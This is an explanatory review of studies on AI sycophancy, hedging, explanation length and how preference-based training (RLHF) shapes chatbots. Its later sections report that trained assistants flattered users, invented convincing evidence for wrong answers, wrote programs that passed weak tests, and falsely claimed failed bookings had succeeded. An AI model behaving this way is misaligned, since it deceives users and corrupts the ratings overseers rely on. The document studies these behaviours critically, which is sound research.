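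Showing people the evidence does not always help either. In *PaperTrail* (2026), 26 people used an interface that showed the claims in an AI's answers about research papers alongside the evidence for them. They trusted the AI less than with an ordinary interface but did not rely on it significantly less. An experiment this small could easily have missed a reduction in reliance.

*U-Lens* (Mei, Liu and colleagues, 2026) helps people decide what to check in a long answer. It groups the doubtful parts, puts the most important first, explains the concern and suggests what to do. In a study of 18 people, participants checked answers more efficiently and with less perceived workload than with an interface that only showed confidence cues. Performance and ratings improved together, perhaps because the system made checking easier. Vasconcelos and colleagues gave a similar reason why some explanations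 reduce overreliance.

### Longer explanations made people more confident

The wording of an answer can also affect how much people believe it. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) showed 301 people questions with answers from GPT-3.5, Google's PaLM 2 or GPT-4o. Participants read the model's explanation and estimated the probability that its answer was correct.

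In the main comparison, 179 people saw explanations of three lengths. For GPT-3.5, the long explanations had a median of 115 words and the short ones 34. The briefest replies stated only the answer and how sure the model was, in about nine words. People were most confident in answers with long explanations and least confident in the briefest replies.

The extra words did not help people tell right answers from wrong ones. The researchers measured how often a person gave a higher probability to a randomly chosen right answer than to a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing would give 50%. The figure was 54% with long explanations and 57% with the briefest replies, and the statistical test favoured no difference. The models' own internal probabilities scored much higher, at about 75% to 78%.

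Participants did not say which explanations they liked, so the study does not directly test for a performance–preference dissociation. But if people judge a chatbot partly by how convincing it sounds, longer answers could improve its ratings without helping anyone catch its mistakes. Steyvers and colleagues suspect that training on people's preferences encourages such answers.

The researchers also varied whether the model wrote that it was sure, somewhat sure or not sure. They then simulated a more honest chatbot by keeping only the cases where this wording matched the model's internal confidence. People's estimates became more accurate, but their own answers to multiple-choice questions did not improve. Most lacked the knowledge to find a better answer, even when they rightly doubted the model's.

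### "I'm not sure, but"

In *I'm Not Sure, But* (2024), Kim, Liao and colleagues asked 404 people eight yes-or-no medical questions and let them use any source they liked. Most participants also saw answers that the researchers had collected from Microsoft's Copilot in Bing in July 2023, four right and four wrong, and could look for a better answer if they doubted one.

For some people, half of the answers began with a first-person hedge such as "I'm not sure, but it seems", and for others, half began with an impersonal hedge such as "It's not clear, but it seems". The researchers chose at random which answers to hedge, so wrong answers were no more likely to be hedged than right ones.

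| | No AI | No hedges | Impersonal hedges | First-person hedges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 74% | 64% | 68% | 73% |
| Agreement with the AI | 58% | 81% | 78% | 75% |
| Confidence in the AI's answers, out of 5 | – | 3.95 | 3.80 | 3.66 |
| Trust in the AI's ability and honesty, out of 5 | – | 3.90 | 4.00 | 3.86 |
| Willingness to use the AI, out of 5 | – | 3.25 | 3.36 | 2.91 |

First-person hedges led to a clear performance–preference dissociation. People who saw them gave significantly more right answers than those who saw no hedges, but were significantly less willing to use the system. One participant described it as "very non-committal in its answers". Ratings of its ability and honesty were not significantly lower, so a questionnaire with only those items would not have detected the lower willingness to use it.

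Impersonal hedges did not have this drawback. People were significantly more willing to use the AI when it used impersonal hedges than when it used first-person ones, and the five-point difference in accuracy between the two was not significant. Impersonal wording might therefore be a good compromise, but its four-point accuracy advantage over no hedges was not significant either.

Random hedges helped because the AI was wrong half the time, which made almost any extra doubt useful. In the first-person group, when the AI was wrong, participants' accuracy was 52% with a hedge and 44% without one. When the AI was right, it was 89% with a hedge and 92% without. If these differences held for other systems, random first-person hedges would improve overall accuracy only when the AI was wrong on more than about a quarter of questions. For impersonal hedges, the AI would have to be wrong on more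 than two fifths.

A chatbot that hedged mainly when it was likely to be wrong should do better than this. The models' internal probabilities in the experiment by Steyvers and colleagues suggest that such hedging is at least partly possible. It might also lower ratings less, because users would see fewer hedges on correct answers, but Kim and colleagues did not test it.

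## Advice that agrees with the user

People were less willing to use a chatbot that sounded unsure, and they may be equally reluctant to return to one that tells them they are wrong. Sycophancy is an AI's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy or good advice. Three studies from 2026 measured both how agreeable advice affects people and how much they like it, and the results seem to conflict.

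Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) found in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* that when an AI agreed with people about a personal conflict, they felt surer they were right and rated the advice more highly. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) found in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* that a sycophantic chatbot moved people away from their first inclination on average, and that a more sycophantic version was slightly less popular. Hall and Hart compared chatbots that validated people, challenged them or did neither on purpose. Lee (2026) describes their study in Korean in *맞장구치는 AI를 고르는 건 사람이다*.

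### How often chatbots take the user's side

Cheng and colleagues gave 11 language models, including GPT-4o and versions of Claude and Gemini, thousands of messages from people describing something they had done or might do. They then calculated how often each model endorsed the action:

endorsement rate = replies that clearly affirm the action / replies that clearly affirm or reject it.

According to the abstract, AI affirmed users' actions 49% more often than humans did. The figure should be 49 percentage points, so the usual wording makes the difference sound much smaller than it was. On general requests for advice, humans endorsed 39% of actions and the models averaged 48 points higher, or about 87%. A 48% increase on 39% would give only about 58%. On a second set of messages, the models endorsed 51% of actions and humans endorsed none. A percentage increase from zero is undefined, so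 an average that includes this set has to be in points.

The zero in the second set is by design. The researchers took 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, choosing only posts on which the forum had ruled against the writer. The Decoder describes one case in which someone had hung their rubbish on a tree in a park without bins. The top-voted human reply said visitors are supposed to take their rubbish home, but GPT-4o called the person's intention to clean up "commendable".

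The 87% counts only replies that clearly took a side. For the median model, only 885 of the replies to 3,027 general requests did, so a typical model clearly endorsed the user's action in about a quarter of all its replies. When the models took a side, they still sided with users far more often than people did.

Conlon and Schwardmann measured sycophancy by counting arguments. In their experiment, 62% of the arguments an ordinary chatbot raised supported what the user was already inclined to do. They also sent the same opening messages to 54 other models from eight companies, and all of them gave more supporting than opposing arguments. The chatbot in the experiment was more sycophantic than about 65% of these models. The two teams therefore agree that current chatbots favour the user, but disagree about the effects.

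### Surer of being right in a quarrel

In two of the three experiments by Cheng and colleagues, 1,605 people imagined themselves in one of four conflicts from the Reddit forum. In each case, the forum had ruled against the person, but GPT-4o had sided with that person. Each participant read one reply that either defended or criticised the behaviour. In the third experiment, 800 people recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it for eight rounds with either a sycophantic or a critical chatbot. The sycophantic chatbot endorsed people's actions about as often as leading commercial models do.

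The table shows how much higher or lower the average rating was with sycophantic advice than with critical advice, on seven-point scales. All the differences were statistically significant.

| | Imagined conflicts, first experiment | Imagined conflicts, second experiment | Real conflicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief in being right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
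| Quality of the advice | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Trust in the adviser's ability | +0.47 | +0.68 | +0.43 |
| Trust in the adviser's integrity | +0.61 | +0.68 | +0.45 |
| Willingness to return to the adviser | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

Repairing the relationship could mean apologising, trying to improve the situation or changing one's own behaviour. Participants also wrote letters to the other person in the conflict. In these letters, 75% of those given critical advice apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those given sycophantic advice. This analysis was exploratory, but it is useful because it doesn't depend on people's predictions of what they would do. The sycophantic replies were less likely to mention the other person or consider their point of view, which may partly explain the difference.

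The effects were smaller for real conflicts, perhaps because people already had firm opinions about their own quarrels. But they were still substantial for a single conversation, at about one point on the scale for feeling right and half a point for willingness to make amends.

In the second experiment, the researchers told some people that the reply came from a person and others that it came from an AI. People who thought it came from a person trusted the source more, by 1.09 points for integrity, and rated the same words as better advice. But the label did not significantly change how right they felt or how willing they were to repair the relationship. People who report low trust in an AI may therefore be just as open to its influence, which is another reason not to use trust ratings to measure reliance.

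### Less extreme choices in 30 other tasks

Conlon and Schwardmann recruited 1,510 people in the United States in March 2026. Each did ten of 30 tasks, such as estimating a tax bill, investing money, forecasting a company's earnings or deciding how much to give a stranger. Most tasks had real money at stake. People read about a task and indicated which way they were leaning. They then either decided immediately or first used a chatbot for about three minutes.

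The researchers instructed the baseline version of the chatbot to be friendly and concise, and gave a more sycophantic version an extra instruction to help people feel confident about their leaning and their reasons. They ran each version on GPT-4o and the newer GPT-5.2. Every participant did some tasks without a chat and some with each version.

The main measure was the gap between the average choices of people who had leaned in opposite directions. Suppose that, in the sharing task, people who lean towards giving a lot send $2.00 on average and people who lean towards giving little send $0.80. The gap is $1.20. If the averages after a chat are $1.90 and $0.95, the gap has shrunk to $0.95, so the chat has made choices less polarised. The researchers used standard deviations, a measure of how much people's choices vary, to combine tasks with different units:

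change in the gap = (shift among people leaning up) − (shift among people leaning down) = −0.113 − 0.103 = −0.216.

Without a chat, the gap was 1.03 standard deviations, so the baseline chatbot reduced it by about a fifth. It significantly reduced the gap in ten tasks. The clearest sign of an increase, in a task about how much people would pay for coffee, was borderline. Of 249 researchers who answered a survey about the experiment, 82% had expected the chatbot to push people further in the direction they already favoured.

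About a third of the reduction depends on how the researchers treated three tasks with only two options. In such tasks, a person who changes their mind can only move to the other side, so even random switching looks like moderation. When the researchers used people's certainty about the options instead of their choices in these tasks, the reduction fell to 0.13, which was still significant.

With the more sycophantic version, 77% of the considerations supported the user's leaning, and the chat no longer reduced the gap significantly (−0.03). So sycophancy did affect people. But Conlon and Schwardmann argue that an ordinary chatbot gives enough information and opposing arguments to outweigh its bias towards the user. Someone who leans towards a generous gift has probably already thought of reasons for it, and may learn more from one reason against it than from two more in favour.

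People may also have become more moderate simply because they spent three more minutes on the problem. The researchers reject this explanation because the effect was no larger in tasks where people deliberated for longer, and because it depended on what the chatbot wrote. But extra time could have moderated people's choices with both versions of the chatbot, and the stronger sycophancy of one version could have cancelled that effect. A third group that had to think alone for three minutes would show whether extra time is enough to moderate choices. Jessica proposes a similar baseline, a plain pause, for testing cognitive forcing functions.

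### Agreement compared with criticism or with no advice

These results conflict less than they seem to, because the two teams compared sycophantic advice with different things. Conlon and Schwardmann compared it with no advice, and Cheng and colleagues compared it with criticism. Here is an invented example of how people might rate their belief that they were right in a quarrel, out of seven:

| No advice | Sycophantic advice | Critical advice |
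|---|---|---|
| 5.2 | 5.0 | 4.0 |

Sycophantic advice appears to make people slightly less sure of themselves when the first two figures are compared, but a full point surer when the last two are. Both comparisons are valid. Cheng and colleagues had no group without advice and no neutral adviser, because they found that people often took neutral replies as agreement. Their experiments therefore can't establish whether the sycophantic advice raised people's certainty, the criticism lowered it, or both.

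Differences between the tasks could also account for some of the disagreement. Admitting fault in a quarrel requires a person to think less well of their own behaviour, unlike revising a tax estimate. The chatbot also has less information about a quarrel, since it gets only one side's account. For a tax estimate, it has the same facts as the user and can do the calculation, so even a flattering reply may contain something useful.

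Conlon and Schwardmann tested whether moral tasks were different and found that the baseline chatbot reduced the gap about as much in those as in the rest. But their moral tasks were ones such as splitting a few dollars with a stranger or judging an economic policy, where few people would have had a personal grievance to defend. The researchers think sycophancy might do more harm where identity or self-image is at stake.

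The evidence from politics is mixed. PsyPost's *sycophantic chatbots inflate peoples perceptions that they are better than average* covers three experiments in which people discussed topics such as gun control and abortion with chatbots. Conlon and Schwardmann note that standard models had no effect on attitudes in this research, while more explicitly sycophantic or contrary ones sometimes did. People also saw the sycophantic chatbots as unbiased and the disagreeable ones as highly biased, which makes ratings of fairness a poor test for sycophancy. Cheng and colleagues similarly noticed that people's comments often described a sycophantic model as "objective" or "fair".

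Differences between the participants are a less likely explanation. Both teams recruited adults in the United States, with average ages of 38 and 43. Unusual familiarity with AI among Conlon and Schwardmann's participants could matter, because weekly users became more moderate after a chat than less frequent users did. But Cheng and colleagues' results held after they accounted for familiarity with AI and many other personal traits.

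### How much people like agreement

Hall and Hart asked 438 people to choose a relationship problem that mattered to them and discuss it with one of three chatbots. One validated the person's thoughts, one challenged them, and one was a popular model without special instructions. According to Lee, people with the validating chatbot liked it more, enjoyed the conversation more and were keener to use it again. People whose chatbot challenged them felt they had learned more, wrote longer messages and explained their thoughts in more depth. The model without special instructions was similar to the validating chatbot in how much people liked it, how much they enjoyed the conversation and how much thought they put into it.

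Participants reported their own liking, enjoyment, learning and willingness to reuse the chatbot, while the researchers measured length and depth from what people wrote. Lee writes in the opening summary that people learned more from the challenging chatbot, but in the fuller description that they felt they had learned more. The difference matters because people can feel they have learned something without being able to use it.

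The self-reports also conflicted, with participants more willing to use the validating chatbot again but more likely to say they had learned something from the challenging one. A company's choice between the two would therefore depend on which question it asked. People seem to have recognised a benefit of being challenged without wanting to repeat the experience, and a satisfaction survey that doesn't ask about learning would miss that benefit.

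Conlon and Schwardmann found no appetite for extra agreement. After each chat, people rated it for usefulness and enjoyment on five-point scales and chose whether to have the same chatbot or a different one in a future task. For a random 1% of participants, one of these choices actually took effect. The table shows the average difference that each change to the chatbot made:

| | Average | More sycophantic instead of baseline | GPT-5.2 instead of GPT-4o |
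|---|---|---|---|
| Usefulness, out of 5 | 3.52 | −0.07 | +0.18 |
| Enjoyment, out of 5 | 3.51 | −0.03 | +0.12 |
| Chose the same chatbot again | 65% | −1.5 points | +5.3 points |

People rated the more sycophantic version significantly lower for usefulness and enjoyment, but the difference in how often they chose it again was only borderline significant. With about 5,000 chats for each version, even tiny differences can be statistically significant, and few users would notice a change of 0.03 points. Using the newer model changed people's ratings much more than adding sycophancy did. Still, the result is strong evidence that these participants did not, on average, want a chatbot more sycophantic than the baseline in tasks like these.

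The three sets of ratings are easier to reconcile in order of how agreeable the chatbots were:

| Comparison | Study | Which one people rated higher |
|---|---|---|
| Critical or sycophantic | Cheng and colleagues | Sycophantic |
| Challenging or validating | Hall and Hart | Validating |
| Default or validating | Hall and Hart | About the same |
| Default or more sycophantic | Conlon and Schwardmann | Default, very slightly |

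People may like a chatbot more as it moves from opposing them to mostly agreeing with them, but like it no more if it agrees further. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that companies may already have set their models close to the level of sycophancy that users like best. Cheng and colleagues think that training for immediate user satisfaction has probably pushed models in that direction. If both are right, users will not ask for more sycophancy, but a company that reduces it may still lose some users.

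This interpretation combines results from different tasks, so it needs a direct test in which the same four chatbots, from critical to very sycophantic, advise people on both personal conflicts and financial decisions. Money could also have affected the ratings. Someone who earns a bonus for an accurate forecast has a reason to value information over reassurance, and nobody in the conflict experiments earned more by being right.

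The claim that the default and validating chatbots were equally popular is also imprecise. If Hall and Hart divided their participants evenly, each group had 146 people, and the margin of error for a difference between two groups would be nearly a quarter of a standard deviation in either direction. Their experiment would not be able to detect a difference as small as the one in Conlon and Schwardmann's.

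Whether participants could compare models also matters. Cheng and colleagues write that users prefer sycophantic models, but each of their participants used only one model, so none tried both kinds and chose between them. Conlon and Schwardmann's participants had about three chats with each version, so they had more chance to notice a difference, though they did not know which version they were using.

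None of the three studies tested a chatbot only slightly less sycophantic than today's, such as one that gave as many opposing as supporting arguments. Designers would most likely consider this change. People's dislike of an adviser that always criticises them is weak evidence that they would dislike a balanced one. The devil's advocate in the experiment by Ma and colleagues was also unpopular, but it argued against every choice, including the correct ones.

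### What the studies measured about decision quality

In the imagined conflicts, the Reddit forum's verdict is treated as the right answer, and by that standard all the sycophantic replies were wrong and all the critical ones were right. People rated the wrong advice more highly and were influenced by it, so this is a real gap between ratings and judgement. But the researchers included no conflict in which the participant had behaved well. In such conflicts, a chatbot that always criticises would presumably do badly, because it would persuade people to apologise when they had done nothing wrong. A fair comparison would include both kinds of conflict, just as experiments on decision aids need both right and wrong recommendations.

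No outside party judged who was right in the real conflicts. Some participants may have been right, in which case greater certainty would have been an improvement. Cheng and colleagues can claim that sycophantic advice left people less willing to make amends than critical advice did, but not that it led them to make worse decisions. They also did not follow up to find out who apologised. "Dependence", in the paper's title, is a strong word for people's stated willingness to return after one conversation or a single reply.

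Hall and Hart's measures are less closely tied to decision quality. Longer and more detailed messages might reflect careful thought, but someone who feels misunderstood may also write at length to defend themselves. Lee does not report whether people handled their relationship problems any better afterwards. The experiment therefore shows a conflict between liking and engagement, and engagement may or may not lead to better decisions.

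Only Conlon and Schwardmann could compare people's answers with correct ones, and only in the seven of their 30 tasks that had an objectively right answer. People's errors in those tasks were 0.12 standard deviations smaller after a chat with the baseline chatbot than without one. The more sycophantic version reduced errors by less, though the difference between the versions was not significant in every analysis. People also rated the baseline version slightly higher, so there was no performance–preference dissociation.

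For the other tasks, the researchers relied on confidence. People were more certain that their choice was the best one for them after a chat with the baseline chatbot, and the researchers conclude from this that the chat improved subjective decisions. But flattery can make people more confident without helping them, so the increase in certainty doesn't show that their decisions improved. In the same study, the more sycophantic version increased people's certainty more than the baseline did, but reduced their errors on the objective tasks less. A company that judged its chatbot by how confident users felt afterwards would have picked the version that helped them less on the objective tasks.

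## How training on preference ratings rewards answers people lean on

A company can use people's ratings to train a chatbot as well as to choose between finished ones. Training can turn a modest preference among raters into something the chatbot does almost every time. Whether people then rely on more wrong answers depends on what the raters preferred and how well they could tell right answers from wrong ones.

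### From comparisons to a trained assistant

The usual method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). It starts with a language model that can already predict text and, in most cases, imitate example answers. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, describe the rest of the process:

1. People see two or more answers to the same prompt and pick the one they prefer.
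2. Developers train a preference model on these choices. It gives every answer a score, called a reward, and learns to give higher scores to the kinds of answer people picked.
3. The assistant answers new prompts, the preference model scores the answers, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely.

Nothing in this process checks whether an answer is true, unless the raters do. Developers now often add training data generated from written rules, but human feedback still plays a central role, according to Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*

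The standard formula for the preference model is named after the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry. If r(a) and r(b) are the rewards for two answers, then

P(a preferred to b) = σ(r(a) − r(b)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t)).

Equal rewards mean a 50% chance that a person prefers either answer, and a larger gap means a more lopsided choice.

When they train the assistant, developers usually subtract a penalty for drifting away from the starting model. The size of the penalty is β times a standard measure of how much the probabilities of the answers have changed. If π₀(y) is the probability that the starting model gives answer y, the best possible result of training is

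π(y) ∝ π₀(y) · exp(r(y)/β).

The symbol ∝ means that the results still have to be rescaled so that they add up to 1. A small β means a weak penalty, so the rewards have more influence. (Some papers, including Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, define β the other way round, so that a larger β means stronger optimisation.)

### How a 60% preference can become 98% of answers

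Suppose an assistant can answer a question confidently or with a hedge, and raters choose the confident answer 60% of the time. The odds are 60 to 40, or 1.5, so the reward gap is ln 1.5, or about 0.405. Training multiplies the starting odds of a confident answer by exp(0.405/β), which is 1.5 to the power of 1/β.

| Confident answers before training | After training, β = 1 | After training, β = 0.5 | After training, β = 0.1 |
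|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60% | 69% | 98% |
| 10% | 14% | 20% | 87% |
| 1% | 1.5% | 2.2% | 37% |

With equal starting odds and β = 1, the assistant gives confident answers exactly as often as raters chose them. With β = 0.1, it almost never hedges, although raters preferred the hedge in two comparisons out of five. Real training only approximates these ideal results, because preference models are imperfect and developers stop training at some point.

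This is harmful only if the preferred answer also leads people to rely on the assistant when they shouldn't. Suppose the confident answer is right on 80% of questions. If raters can't tell when it is wrong, they may choose it 60% of the time whether it is right or wrong, and strong training will make the assistant confident in both cases. But raters who choose it 70% of the time when it is right and 20% when it is wrong also prefer it 60% of the time overall. With β = 0.1, the assistant would then give the confident answer almost always when it is right and almost never when it is wrong, provided the preference model can distinguish the two kinds of question.

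So whether raters like a confident answer less when it is wrong matters more than how much they like confident answers overall. Participants in the experiment by Steyvers and colleagues could barely tell a chatbot's right answers from its wrong ones. This is some reason for concern, although comparing two answers may be easier than judging one.

### Raters prefer agreement, but only slightly

Sharma, Tong and colleagues looked for this kind of problem in 15,000 comparisons from a public Anthropic dataset used to train assistants. They had GPT-4 label how the two answers in each pair differed on 23 features, such as truthfulness and empathy, then estimated how much each feature affected people's choices. Agreement with the user's beliefs was one of the best predictors of which answer people chose, but no single feature changed an answer's chance of being chosen by more than about 6 percentage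 points. Raters also favoured truthful answers.

The researchers then used 266 common misconceptions to test the preference model that Anthropic had trained Claude 2 with. The model scored a persuasive answer that agreed with the misconception higher than a plain correction 95% of the time. This comparison favoured the agreeing answers, because the researchers had picked each one from 4,096 attempts, while the plain corrections gave no explanation. When the corrections explained why the user was wrong, the model usually scored them higher. Even then, it scored the agreeing answer higher 45% of the time on the hardest misconceptions.

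Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) revisited the question at Meta in *From Preference Data to Personalization*. Unlike the earlier analysis, theirs separated cases where the user deserved agreement from cases where the assistant should have corrected or qualified the user's claim. An AI grader scored how agreeable each answer was in three datasets, including the one from Anthropic.

| | Anthropic | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
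|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred answer was more agreeable | 35.5% | 28.4% | 15.8% |
| Both equally agreeable | 39.6% | 51.8% | 69.8% |
| Preferred answer was less agreeable | 24.9% | 19.8% | 14.3% |
| Gap, all claims | +10.6 points | +8.6 points | +1.5 points |
| Gap, valid factual claims | +14.5 points | +14.2 points | +4.1 points |
| Gap, invalid moral or interpersonal claims | +3.4 points | +23.4 points | −2.3 points |

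The preference for agreement was often strongest where agreement was appropriate, so the data do not support the simple claim that raters reward flattery. The clearest exception was in Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers to their own prompts. When users there made invalid claims about morals or relationships, they favoured the more agreeable answer by 23 points.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues call the overall preference weak, but a weak preference can still have a large effect after training. With ties excluded, people chose the more agreeable answer about 59% of the time in both the Anthropic and Chatbot Arena data, close to the 60% in the example above. In the Community Alignment data they chose it about 52% of the time, which strong training with β = 0.1 would raise to roughly 73%. This calculation is only an illustration, because more agreeable answers may also have been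 better in other ways, and a preference model can score those qualities separately.

### What training does to sycophancy

Shapira and colleagues worked out when training should make an assistant agree more often with users who are wrong. For a given prompt, agreement increases if

average of exp(r/β) over agreeing answers > average of exp(r/β) over correcting answers.

Because of the exponential, a few answers with very high rewards can outweigh many ordinary ones. Suppose half of an assistant's answers agree with the user and have a reward of 0, and the other half is split equally among ten corrections. Raters prefer the agreeing answer to each of nine corrections 60% of the time, but they prefer the tenth correction to the agreeing answer 99% of the time. With β = 1, the average exponentiated reward is 1 for agreement and 10.5 for correction, so agreement falls from 50% of answers to about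 9%. One excellent correction can therefore reverse the effect of a general preference for agreement, if the assistant can produce it.

To test public preference models, the researchers generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers to each of a set of factual prompts in which the user suggested a wrong answer or challenged a previous one. The models gave the agreeing answers a higher average score on about 30–40% of the prompts.

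They then had a model write several answers to each prompt and kept the highest-scoring one (best-of-N sampling). As the number of answers rose, sycophancy increased on prompts where agreement had scored higher and decreased where correction had scored higher. The model was also more sycophantic overall after RLHF than before it. These results support the proposed mechanism, but the same preference model can make an assistant more sycophantic on some questions and less so on others.

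This may help to explain the mixed results from 2023. Sharma, Tong and colleagues found that Claude 2 became more sycophantic in two ways as Anthropic trained it by reinforcement learning. It gave kinder feedback on work the user liked, and it more often repeated a user's mistake about who wrote a poem. But when they used the same preference model to choose among another model's answers (best-of-N sampling), the chosen answers repeated users' mistakes less often. Some sycophancy was also present before the reinforcement learning began, so ratings could not be its only source.

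Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, traced two forms of sycophancy through 13 versions of openly available models. When a prompt included someone's wrong answer to a multiple-choice question, even models with no training as assistants moved towards that answer. They moved further if the source was a professor than if it was someone unreliable. This deference must come from the text the models originally learned from.

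Models without assistant training mostly kept a correct answer when the user wrote "Are you sure? I don't think that's right." Every version with assistant training gave it up more often, including some that had only learned to imitate example answers and had not yet been trained on preferences. Preference ratings are therefore not needed to produce this behaviour, though they may make it worse. The models were fairly small, with seven or eight billion parameters.

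### Did training make wrong answers more convincing?

Sycophancy is only one way to win approval. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether training a model on human ratings makes people more likely to approve any kind of wrong answer it gives. This is the closest laboratory test of whether such training increases overreliance.

The researchers trained the assistant on two tasks. In the first, it answered a question about a long story and argued for its answer. They trained it with either a preference model built for this task or a general one based on Chatbot Arena votes. In the second, it wrote a computer program. They had too few human ratings to train a preference model for this task, so they rewarded programs that passed the two easiest tests, as a stand-in for the quick checks people tend to make.

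They then asked 35 experienced readers and 10 students with programming experience to judge answers from before and after training. The readers had three minutes per question and could consult the story. The programmers had ten minutes and could run their own tests.

| | Story, task-specific reward | Story, general reward | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in approval after training | 6.0 points | 9.4 points | 14.3 points |
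| Wrong answers approved, before training | 41.0% | 46.7% | 29.6% |
| Wrong answers approved, after training | 65.1% | 70.2% | 47.9% |

The assistant's accuracy barely changed. After training, it gave more consistent arguments for wrong answers and invented more believable evidence. Its programs became harder to read, and wrong ones often passed all the tests the evaluators wrote. The evaluators tried no less hard than before, since they used the full three minutes on the stories and spent slightly longer on the programs.

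In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later reported serious problems with the story task. The code had cut the stories to about a tenth of their average length before the assistant saw them. According to GPT-4o, 86–88% of the shortened stories did not contain enough information to answer the question. The preference models did not see the story at all, so they could reward an argument for sounding convincing but could not check it against the story.

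Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with the general preference model, but gave both models the full story. They also used a newer assistant and had it reason before answering. Its accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they removed the story but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance. The story therefore made a large difference, although the experiment cannot separate the benefit to the assistant from the benefit to the preference model.

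In a reply published in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, Wen's team argues that shortened inputs are common in practice and that real raters often lack time to check a long document. The point about raters is reasonable, but an assistant that can't read the story can't learn the right answer, so training can only make it more persuasive. The original result is therefore better evidence about training an assistant without the information it needs than about ordinary RLHF.

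The criticism is also limited, because Chandna and colleagues reran only one of the three set-ups and did not repeat the tests with human evaluators. In the programming task, the code had shortened only about a third of the problems, and the critics would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the effect. The programming result is still a warning, but about a reward that imitated quick human checks rather than one learned from ratings.

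### Training on feedback from users

Paid raters usually judge answers to someone else's question, while users rate answers to their own. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, studied what might happen if a company trained an assistant directly on users' thumbs-up ratings. A language model played the users. The researchers set it up to reward bad answers in four situations:

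| Situation | What earned a good rating | What the assistant learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Talking about a personal problem | Support for a harmful wish, such as using drugs | Encourage the user |
| Booking a trip when the booking tool fails | No mention of the error | Claim that the booking had succeeded, or talk the user out of it |
| Deciding whether to try something harmful | A good experience after trying it | Leave out the risks |
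| Asking about politics | Agreement with the user's views | Agree even with extreme views |

The assistant, an eight-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3, had already had safety training and seldom behaved in these harmful ways at first, but it began to within a few rounds of training. In the conversations about personal problems, this happened even when only 2% of the simulated users rewarded the harmful behaviour. The assistant then encouraged those users and gave the others appropriate advice. An average satisfaction score would look good in this case, and standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often showed little or no change.

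These results show what training can do if some users reward harmful answers, but not how many real users would. The chosen ratings rewarded bad behaviour from the start. The assumption that users would reward it is quite realistic in the booking example, because a person who can't see that the tool has failed will be pleased to read that the trip is booked. Chandna and colleagues, who include one of the researchers behind this study, also accept that training on user feedback has caused problems in real products.

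### Better raters and more information

Expert raters may be of little use without the time and information to check an answer. The evaluators in the study by Wen and colleagues had relevant experience but still approved many wrong answers under time pressure. Sharma, Tong and colleagues offer indirect support for using experts. In their test with misconceptions, crowd workers without internet access chose the truthful answer less reliably as the misconceptions became harder, but the researchers did not compare these workers with experts.

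It might also help to have someone other than the prompt's writer rate the answers. Someone who believes a false claim may prefer an answer that repeats it, whereas an independent rater may not share the belief. Shapira and colleagues conjecture this but have not tested it. Chatbot Arena users, who judge answers to their own prompts, strongly preferred agreement with invalid moral claims, which fits the conjecture. But the datasets differ in many other ways, and the overall preference for agreement was slightly stronger in the Anthropic data, which paid workers rated.

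### Rewards that check the answer

Where a question has a right answer, developers can reward correctness instead of approval. When Wen and colleagues did this as a comparison, the assistant became more accurate, and its wrong answers misled evaluators far less often than those of the assistants trained on imperfect rewards. This directly supports using checkable rewards, but the check has to be thorough. Their main programming reward was also automatic, and it encouraged programs that passed two easy tests but failed harder ones. There is also no equivalent test for most personal advice.

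### Written rules and penalties for agreement

Developers can also give an AI judge written instructions about what makes a good answer. Sharma, Tong and colleagues tested a simple form of this by adding a request for truthful answers to the text that the Claude 2 preference model scored. Best-of-N sampling produced less sycophantic answers with the request than without it, but they were still much more sycophantic than those chosen by an ideal judge that always favoured the truth.

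Rules written to make an assistant kinder can make it more sycophantic, but they don't always. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had AI judges reward a small model according to written descriptions of values such as empathy and supportiveness. When the descriptions emphasised these values, the model agreed inappropriately 2.95 percentage points more often than when they played the values down. The researchers had picked values likely to have this effect. Among values picked at random, some increased inappropriate agreement and others reduced it.

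Williams and colleagues used an AI judge to remove harmful conversations from the training data. In one version, they gave the judge a written set of principles. Filtering often reduced the harmful behaviour, but no version was clearly best. In the booking task, filtering stopped the assistant from falsely claiming that bookings had succeeded, but the assistant instead learned to discourage people from booking, which is harder to detect.

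Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the reward whenever the assistant agrees with a user who is wrong. They derive the smallest penalty that would stop training from increasing agreement. If an agreeing answer and a correction start out equally likely and the agreeing answer's reward is 0.405 higher, the penalty is 0.405, which leaves both at 50%. Earlier work by other researchers found that penalising agreement reduces sycophancy in best-of-N sampling. The penalty Shapira and colleagues derive is so far only a mathematical result, and using it would require a reliable way to detect both agreement and the user's mistake.

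### Ratings given after the outcome

People may rate advice more accurately once they know how it turned out. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, trained two versions of a shopping assistant, using a language model in place of human raters. The simulated customer rated the conversation immediately for one version, but for the other first found out whether the product met their needs.

The researchers then tested the two versions with 200 people, whose task was to buy a product with a particular feature, such as 8K resolution. The assistant had information about the products' features, but the shoppers did not. The shoppers rated the assistant before and after learning whether their purchase had the feature. The usefulness score was −1 for buying a product without the feature and 0 for buying nothing. For a product with the feature, the score was the lowest price of any such product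 divided by the price paid.

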